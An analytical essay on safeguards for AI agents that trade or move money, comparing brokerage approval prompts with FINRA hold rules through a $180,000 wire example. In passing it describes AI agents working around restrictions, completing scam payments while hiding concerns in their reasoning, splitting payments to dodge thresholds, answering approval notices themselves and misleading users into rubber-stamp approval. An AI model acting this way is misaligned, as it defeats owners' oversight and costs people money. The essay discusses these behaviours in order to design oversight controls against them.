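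Some brokerage firms require confirmation themselves. Since September 29, Webull has held orders that arrive through its hosted connection until the customer confirms them in Webull, even if the agent's software fails to ask her. TradeStation also enforces confirmation of every order.

When Robinhood's approval option is off, Elena's protection depends on the outside agent she uses and its software. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool for simulating an order and another for placing it. An agent can use the first to show Elena the order's details and any warnings, then wait for her reply before using the second. But the *Agentic Trading overview* warns that the agent can trade without her confirmation if she has told it to act without asking.

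tastytrade uses an automated check that sits between these two approaches. Before placing an order, the agent must run a simulation of that exact order and obtain a code that is valid for 60 seconds. The agent can't simulate the purchase of one share and then use the code to buy a thousand. But the same agent obtains the code and uses it, so tastytrade warns that the code is "not human approval." An unattended agent can pass the check by itself.

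For large payments, a confirmation that the agent can't answer or switch off is much safer than one that relies on the agent to ask, because agents don't always respect the limits people give them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that agents worked around restrictions.

A firm also has to apply the check to every route into the account. Webull's hosted connection requires confirmation, but its tools for customers' own computers let an agent trade without it. Those tools come with a $10,000 limit on each order and a 1,000-share cap. An agent that made ten $9,000 purchases would stay within the dollar limit but spend $90,000 in total. Limits on single orders therefore work best alongside a limit on total spending, such as the balance of a separate account.

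### The bot that gave away its holdings

On February 22, 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X but instead sent everything it had, about $250,000 by its own account. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes," according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

The bot had no connection to a brokerage account, so the case is not evidence that the brokers' controls failed. It does show that telling an agent to be careful gives little protection without a limit on what the agent can do. If the wallet had blocked any transfer above $500, the bot could not have given away its holdings in one payment, whatever caused the mistake.

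A human check would probably have worked too, if it had shown the amount the bot was about to send. A prompt that described the payment only as "a small tip" might have made things worse by reassuring the approver. An automated simulation like tastytrade's would have caught a change between the preview and the payment, but not a wrong amount that appeared in both.

Customers who suffer a similar loss in a brokerage account may have little protection. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a brokerage firm fails and assets are missing, but it doesn't cover an unwanted trade at a solvent firm. Finder reviewed the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, which may help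 explain a loss, but Robinhood doesn't promise to reimburse the customer.

### How often agents ask and users approve

An approval prompt prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user says no. AI developers have published some figures on both steps, mostly for tasks other than trading.

OpenAI trained Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, to ask for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The *Operator System Card* (January 2025) reports that the agent asked in 92 percent of cases on a test of about 600 risky tasks. OpenAI has since replaced Operator, and newer agents may do better, so the figure is most useful as a reason not to rely on the agent alone to ask for approval.

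The clearest figure on how users respond to approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users approved 93 percent of the prompts they saw. Most of these were probably for commands and file changes. People may check a $10,000 trade more carefully than a routine command, but they may also become less careful after approving many small trades.

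Even a careful user can have a high approval rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 980, or 98 percent. A user who approves 930 might have rejected all 20 wrong actions and 50 good ones, or 70 good ones and none of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 93 percent in both cases, so developers need to measure how many of the wrong actions users reject.

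If *a* is the share of wrong actions that the agent asks about, and *r* the share of those that the user rejects, then:

share of wrong actions stopped = *a* × *r*

If an agent asks for approval before 92 percent of risky actions, as in OpenAI's test, and users reject 50 percent of the wrong actions they see, an invented rate, prompts would stop 46 percent of wrong actions. If the agent always asked, prompts would stop 50 percent. If users rejected 80 percent and the agent still asked at the original 92 percent rate, prompts would stop about 74 percent. In this example, clearer prompts would help far more than more frequent ones. The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to ask about wrong actions as about other risky ones. That may be too optimistic, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may not recognize the risk.

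Many users eventually turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

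Relying on users to interrupt an agent can work well for programming, where they can often undo a bad change. It is much riskier for trades, because a customer who interrupts after a buy order has gone through still owns the stock. The brokerage Public warns customers that it won't alert them before an agent trades and that they can't reverse completed trades. A trading firm could test its approval prompts by inserting harmless errors into simulated orders, such as a wrong quantity, and counting how many customers notice.

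### What regulators expect

US regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. The law firm Debevoise explains in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that the SEC and FINRA see a firm's duties as unchanged when it uses generative AI to give customers recommendations or advice. The company behind a trading agent must also consider whether it needs to register as a broker-dealer or an investment adviser.

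FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms consider where to keep a "human in the loop," how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from January 2026, notes that agents may execute trades with varying levels of human oversight. It doesn't specify which trades a person should approve, and asks firms for feedback that could inform future guidance.

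The report for 2027 is stricter. FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

FINRA's suggestion to keep agents away from trading systems seems to be mainly about agents that firms use in their own business, so it may not conflict with the services that seven brokerage firms now sell. Elena, by contrast, chooses and instructs her agent herself. Her firm can't supervise an outside agent as closely as its own software, but it can control which orders it accepts. A confirmation step at the firm is therefore one of the few safeguards that work whichever agent she uses.

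The SEC's approach is less detailed. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's director of investment management told advisers in October not to wait for AI guidance. Members of Congress had already questioned the SEC about the safety of trading agents after Robinhood launched its tools, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). In the UK, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what the financial regulator expects of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. That wider scope makes sense because the company that designs an approval prompt often doesn't hold the money.

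For now, brokerage firms largely decide for themselves whether a person must approve an agent's trades. Their terms leave most of the losses with customers, so firms save little money by preventing a bad trade, and an approval step may drive away customers who want speed. But competition could also lead firms to require approval. Inskip ranked Interactive Brokers first partly because of its confirmation step, and Webull added one to its hosted connection in September.

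## Applying the hold procedure to an AI agent's transactions

No US rule on temporary holds mentions AI agents. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), a guide from the law firm Duane Morris, says US firms still work under general rules that predate the technology. FINRA held a roundtable on AI in September and is drafting guidance on AI tools, but its October agenda gives no definite date for the guidance. For now, a firm that wants to hold a suspicious order from a customer's agent has to work out how the existing definitions apply.

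### Whether the hold rules cover an agent's order

Suppose Walter, the 74-year-old whose nephew Dean holds his power of attorney, lets an AI agent pay bills from his brokerage account, and the agent orders a large wire that Walter doesn't want. Walter is a specified adult because of his age, so the firm can hold the wire under Rule 2165 if it reasonably believes someone is exploiting him. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on why the agent placed the order.

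The agent may simply have misread its instructions. The trading bot Lobstar Wilde meant to send someone $100 but sent about $250,000 by its own figure, or $450,000 according to Marino and Juels (2025) in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. If Walter's agent made a similar mistake, the firm would struggle to find any exploitation. One part of Rule 2165's definition of exploitation covers an act or omission "by a person" to gain control of the customer's money by deception or pressure, or to convert it. In an article on AI agents, FINRA says "we're clearly not referring to people." The company that built the agent may count as a person, but it didn't cause the mistake in order to take Walter's money.

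The other part of the definition is less clear. It covers the "wrongful or unauthorized taking, withholding, appropriation, or use" of the customer's funds, without specifying who must be responsible. A firm could argue that a wire Walter never wanted is an unauthorized use of his funds. The wording allows this, but it stretches exploitation to cover an accident, and FINRA doesn't appear to have endorsed that reading. A firm that relied on it could lose the safe harbor. The proposed Rule 2166 wouldn't help either, because it requires a deceptive scheme by a third party.

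The rules fit much better if a fraudster has deceived the agent. The fraudster is a person trying to gain control of Walter's money through deception, and FINRA's definition doesn't require that Walter himself be deceived. So the firm could probably hold the wire even if the fraudster had never contacted Walter.

For a younger customer such as Elena, who is 45, the firm would have to rely on Rule 2166. The January draft requires a scheme that "targets a customer," and a fake invoice sent to Elena's agent would probably qualify. FINRA says it intends the definition to be broad, and the definition includes account takeover, in which the thief may never deceive the customer.

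Agents do fall for such schemes. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave AI agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The agents ran on six models, each from a different company, and completed the fraudulent step in 11 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the model. They went ahead in 28 percent of the scams involving a payment, but in only 2 percent of those involving passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Each site showed a warning sign before the final step, which many real scams don't. On the other hand, these rates count only visits to scam sites, so they don't show how often agents lose money in everyday use.

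Dean could also control the agent himself, perhaps by changing its instructions so that it pays his company. Rule 2165 would still apply, because Dean would be using the agent to exploit Walter. The rule's definition of exploitation covers acts through "any other authority," which should include control of software that Walter has authorized. Dean's control would be hard to prove, because his order would look the same to the firm as one the agent placed for Walter, and the AI company would probably have the record of who changed the instructions.

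The rules therefore cover most theft through an agent, at least from older customers, but probably not a mistake by the agent. A procedure for agents would need to cover both, since the firm often can't tell theft from a mistake when the order arrives.

### How a hold differs from an approval prompt

Nobody appears to have proposed the brokerage hold as a model for controlling AI agents. Marino and Juels come closest. They observe that banks and other institutions can stop ordinary payments, and they cite a survey of state hold laws. They also suggest that cryptocurrency platforms able to freeze funds could require proof of human approval for unusual transactions, such as a biometric check in a mobile app. But they don't discuss notice periods, time limits or trusted contacts, which make up much of the brokerage procedure.

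Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that the trading industry is interested in other precedents, namely kill switches, which shut an agent off, and circuit breakers, which halt trading when it crosses a set limit. Both suit an agent that is placing hundreds of bad trades, but a hold works better for a single large payment because it stops that payment and gives someone time to ask about it.

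The table compares the hold rules with the approval prompts that agents' software and some brokerage firms use. The entries for Rule 2166 combine the January draft with the ten-day limit in the August filing.

| | Rule 2165 | Model act | Proposed Rule 2166 | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a specified adult | Reasonable belief that a payment may result in exploitation | Reasonable belief that a third party is defrauding an adult customer | Usually any action of a certain type |
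| Who decides | Supervisory, compliance or legal staff | The firm | The same staff as Rule 2165, plus fraud specialists | The user |
| What it stops | A disbursement or transaction | A disbursement | A disbursement or transaction | The proposed action |
| Who is told | Everyone authorized on the account and the trusted contact, except suspects | Two state agencies and everyone authorized, except suspects | As under Rule 2165 | The user |
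| Time limit | 55 business days | 25 business days without a court order | 10 business days | Varies (seven days for drafts at Interactive Brokers) |
| If nobody acts | The firm loses its protection if it still refuses to pay | As under Rule 2165 | As under Rule 2165 | The action normally doesn't go ahead |
| Record | A file that FINRA can inspect | Reports to the agencies, and records on request | As under Rule 2165, plus information given to the customer | Depends on the software |
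| Liability | Protection from three FINRA rules, but not from lawsuits | Immunity from lawsuits if the firm acts carefully and in good faith | As under Rule 2165 | The customer usually bears the loss |

Brokerage holds and agent prompts differ most in what happens when nobody acts. When a hold expires, the firm is under pressure to pay because the money belongs to the customer and she asked for it, whereas an unanswered prompt usually stops the action because the user hasn't yet agreed to it. *Right to History* (2026), for example, describes a design for software that checks each of an agent's actions. An action that matches a hold rule waits for a person while the agent carries on with other work, and the software rejects it if the person doesn't answer in time.

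The two cases also differ in whose judgment is in doubt. Under Rule 2165, Walter can't override a hold, because Dean may be telling him what to say. The firm only has to weigh Walter's confirmation against the other evidence. If an agent has made a mistake or accepted a fake invoice, its owner is usually the best person to correct it, so her confirmation should normally end the hold.

### A $180,000 wire

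The connections that brokerage firms now offer to AI agents generally don't let an agent move money out of an account, so this example assumes a firm that allows it. Elena is buying a house. She gives her agent a standing mandate to pay the costs of the purchase as they come due and to sell her fund shares when it needs cash. On Tuesday, the agent reads an email that appears to come from the title company, which handles the payments at closing. The email says the company has changed banks. The agent sells $180,000 of fund shares, and on Wednesday at 10 a.m. it orders a wire to the new account.

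The agent has arguably stayed within its mandate. The email may be genuine, or it may come from a fraudster who has learned when Elena's payment is due. A new payee is weak evidence of fraud, so the firm probably couldn't rely on Rule 2166 even if the SEC had approved it.

The firm could instead get Elena's consent when she connects the agent. She would agree to let the firm hold any wire above a limit she chooses, say $10,000, if an agent orders it and she hasn't confirmed the payee. Firms already delay some requests under contract clauses that can cover the customer's own orders, but this clause would apply only to orders placed by her software.

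| Time | What the firm does if Elena hasn't answered |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Holds the wire and notifies her in its own app |
| Noon | Calls the phone number it had on file before she connected the agent |
| 4 p.m. | Calls her brother Marco, her trusted contact |
| Thursday, 10 a.m. | Cancels the wire and leaves the cash in her account |

#### Placing the hold

To apply the hold, the firm has to know that an agent placed the order. Panelists at an industry conference said that banks had built their defenses for humans, not for software that uses a customer's credentials (American Banker, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). If Elena gave the agent her password, its orders would look like hers and the hold would never start. The firm should therefore require agents to use a separate connection that can't confirm payees or release wires.

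The hold covers only this wire, so the agent can still pay Elena's electricity bill. But it comes too late to prevent the sale, so she may owe tax on the gain even if the wire turns out to be fraudulent. If the firm held every sale as well, Elena would be exposed to price changes and would get many more notices. The firm would do better to ask her about a new payee as soon as the agent enters the bank details, before the agent sells anything.

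#### Notifying Elena

The notice should show the amount, the payee's name and bank, and that the account is new. The firm should take these details from its own records, because the agent's explanation may leave out the problem. Wu and colleagues found 220 cases in which an agent noted a specific concern about a website and then completed the fraudulent step. In 164 of them, the concern appeared only in the agent's reasoning, not in the messages it wrote as it acted.

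Rule 2165 allows electronic notice, so an email to an inbox that the agent manages could satisfy the rule even if Elena never saw it. The agent might even answer the email itself. A notice in the firm's app that she can answer only with her fingerprint or face is much safer, as long as the agent can't operate her phone.

Elena can now call the title company at the number in her contract, not the one in the email. If the company confirms the new account, she releases the wire after a delay of perhaps ten minutes. If it doesn't, she cancels the wire. The firm should follow her decision unless it has strong evidence of fraud or she seems to be acting under pressure. In either case, it could consider a longer hold under whichever FINRA rule applies.

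#### If Elena doesn't answer

Marco can't approve the wire, but he may know that Elena is on a flight until the evening. Rule 4512 lets the firm call him to check her contact details or health, so the firm can ask how to reach her without mentioning the $180,000. It should tell him about the wire only if it suspects exploitation and doesn't suspect him.

If nobody has reached Elena after 24 hours, the firm cancels the wire. This could delay her purchase. Suppose the delay would cost her $3,000 in fees, while a payment to a fraudster would cost her the full $180,000. If *p* is the probability that the wire is fraudulent, canceling is better when:

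*p* × $180,000 > (1 − *p*) × $3,000

This is true when *p* is above about 1.6 percent, or one in 61. An unconfirmed change of bank details shortly before a closing seems riskier than that. If Elena would also lose a deposit, bringing the cost of delay to $20,000, the threshold would rise to 10 percent and the choice would be much harder. She could prepare for this by confirming the title company's account before she boards her flight.

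The firm should keep a record of the order, each notice and the final decision. Duane Morris expects firms that already treat AI logs as records to be best prepared for future regulation. The firm could also use these records to check whether the procedure works, because most owners would decide within a day and the firm could later ask them whether the payment was genuine.

### The case for borrowing from the brokerage rules

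The most useful feature of the brokerage hold is that the firm places it, so it works even if the person giving the order sees no problem. Agents need this kind of check because they may recognize a risk and go ahead anyway. Wu and colleagues found 220 such cases, 45 percent of all those in which an agent completed the fraudulent step. Agents that expressed a concern mostly said they continued because the user had asked, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees or private individuals. Elena's agent could similarly treat her mandate to pay the title company as permission to accept new bank details for the company.

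When the researchers asked the same agents directly whether a website was a scam, the agents correctly identified 95 percent of the sites that had deceived them. The question may have prompted them to look for fraud, so this doesn't prove that they had detected it earlier, but it suggests that a separate check can catch mistakes an agent makes while trying to finish a task. If a brokerage firm had access to the invoice, it could run an automated check on it before contacting Elena. When asked directly, the models also wrongly called up to 9 percent of legitimate sites scams, so if the check flags the invoice, the firm should ask Elena about it rather than automatically refuse the transaction.

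Holds can also be limited to few enough transactions for people to review. Suppose 50,000 of a firm's customers have agents, and each agent places 40 orders a day. Approving every order would require two million decisions a day. If the firm held only large wires to new payees, and each agent sent two of these a year, it would place about 400 holds per business day. If customers answered 90 percent of the notices themselves, staff would have to follow up on only 40 a day.

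Customers approve most of the prompts they see, but sending fewer notices may also lead them to pay more attention to each one. Marino and Juels warn that agents could try to deceive people into giving "rubber-stamp approval." This should be harder when notices are rare and include independent details.

Time limits and records also help, because a prompt can wait unnoticed in an app and the user may never learn why a payment didn't arrive. The brokerage rules require someone at the firm to tell the customer and make a decision by a deadline, and an examiner can later check whether they did.

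### Objections

Agents can act much faster than people can review their actions. Finance Magnates' *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* makes this point about dealers at brokerage firms, who have to check alerts and accounts before acting. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, deceived agents took a median of only two actions between the first clear warning sign and the final step, so a person watching the screen would have little chance to intervene. A hold doesn't require anyone to react that quickly, because the money can't leave until someone answers.

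An agent could still use its speed to get around the trigger. It could split the $180,000 into 19 payments of just under $9,500 each, or make a $5 payment first so that the payee no longer looks new. The firm should add up all payments to the same payee and treat the payee as new until Elena confirms it. An account in her own name at another firm should also count as new, since the agent could move the money there and then send it on.

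An agent could also overwhelm its owner with approval requests. *Right to History* addresses this by deducting each request from the agent's internal budget. A rejected or expired request still uses 20 percent of what the action would have used, so an agent with a budget for ten payments could trigger fewer than 50 refusals. The paper leaves the best rate to future research. A simpler option for a brokerage firm would be to limit requests per day.

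The firm's own staff could face a similar surge. Members of Congress have warned that agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades, according to Finder. Such agents could also fall for the same fake invoice, so a firm that normally handles 40 unanswered holds a day might have thousands. Canceling unanswered wires would protect customers' money on such a day, but it would also stop many legitimate payments.

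For most payments, a simple confirmation at the brokerage firm would be enough, because Elena needs only a few minutes to decide. A firm that already requires one has the most important part of the procedure. Trusted contacts and deadlines become useful when the sum is large and the owner doesn't answer, but they would be excessive for a small purchase such as a $90 office chair.

The brokerage rules are also a poor model for trades. A wire to a title company can usually wait a few hours, but an order to sell a falling stock may be useless by then. An agent can lose a lot of money through many small trades, none of which would justify a hold. Spending caps and separate accounts are better protection against those losses.

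Better agents might make many holds unnecessary. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. In tests on three of the models, this cut the share of deceived agents by 24 percentage points and lowered the task completion rate on legitimate sites by only 3 points. Developers should try this simple measure first. But it wouldn't stop a relative who controls the agent, and even a very low error rate is worrying when one mistake can cost $180,000.

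A hold also requires an institution that can stop the payment. Marino and Juels point out that cryptocurrency transactions generally can't be stopped or reversed unless an exchange, a company that holds customers' wallets, or the issuer of certain coins has control. They describe an attack in which a trading agent called AIxbt sent the attacker about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. If an agent holds the keys to its own wallet, there may be no firm able to check with the agent's owner before a payment goes through.

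#### Why firms might not use it

Even a firm that could place such holds may have little reason to, because its terms usually leave the losses with the customer. Robinhood, according to Finder, says it doesn't control, supervise or audit the outside agents that customers connect. Members of Congress have asked the SEC to clarify when an agent or its developer must register as a broker. Debevoise explains that the legal definition of a broker covers anyone "engaged in the business of effecting securities transactions for the account of others." Registration would give regulators more control over the developer, but it wouldn't determine who pays for a mistaken wire.

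The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the main federal law on consumers' electronic payments, may not settle it either. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, says that newer types of fraud have already exposed gaps in the act and that payments by agents may expose more.

Rule 2165 lets firms decide whether to place a hold, which is a weakness. Marc Fitapelli, a lawyer who represents investors in FINRA arbitration, argues that the rule mainly protects firms because they can do nothing even when the warning signs are credible. An optional hold for AI agents would have the same problem.

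Regulators could link the hold to liability. A firm that sent an agent's large wire to a new payee would have to cover the loss if the payment was fraudulent or mistaken, unless it had first shown the owner accurate details through a secure channel and gotten her approval. Firms would then have a reason to ask her, and little reason to keep holding the money once she approved.
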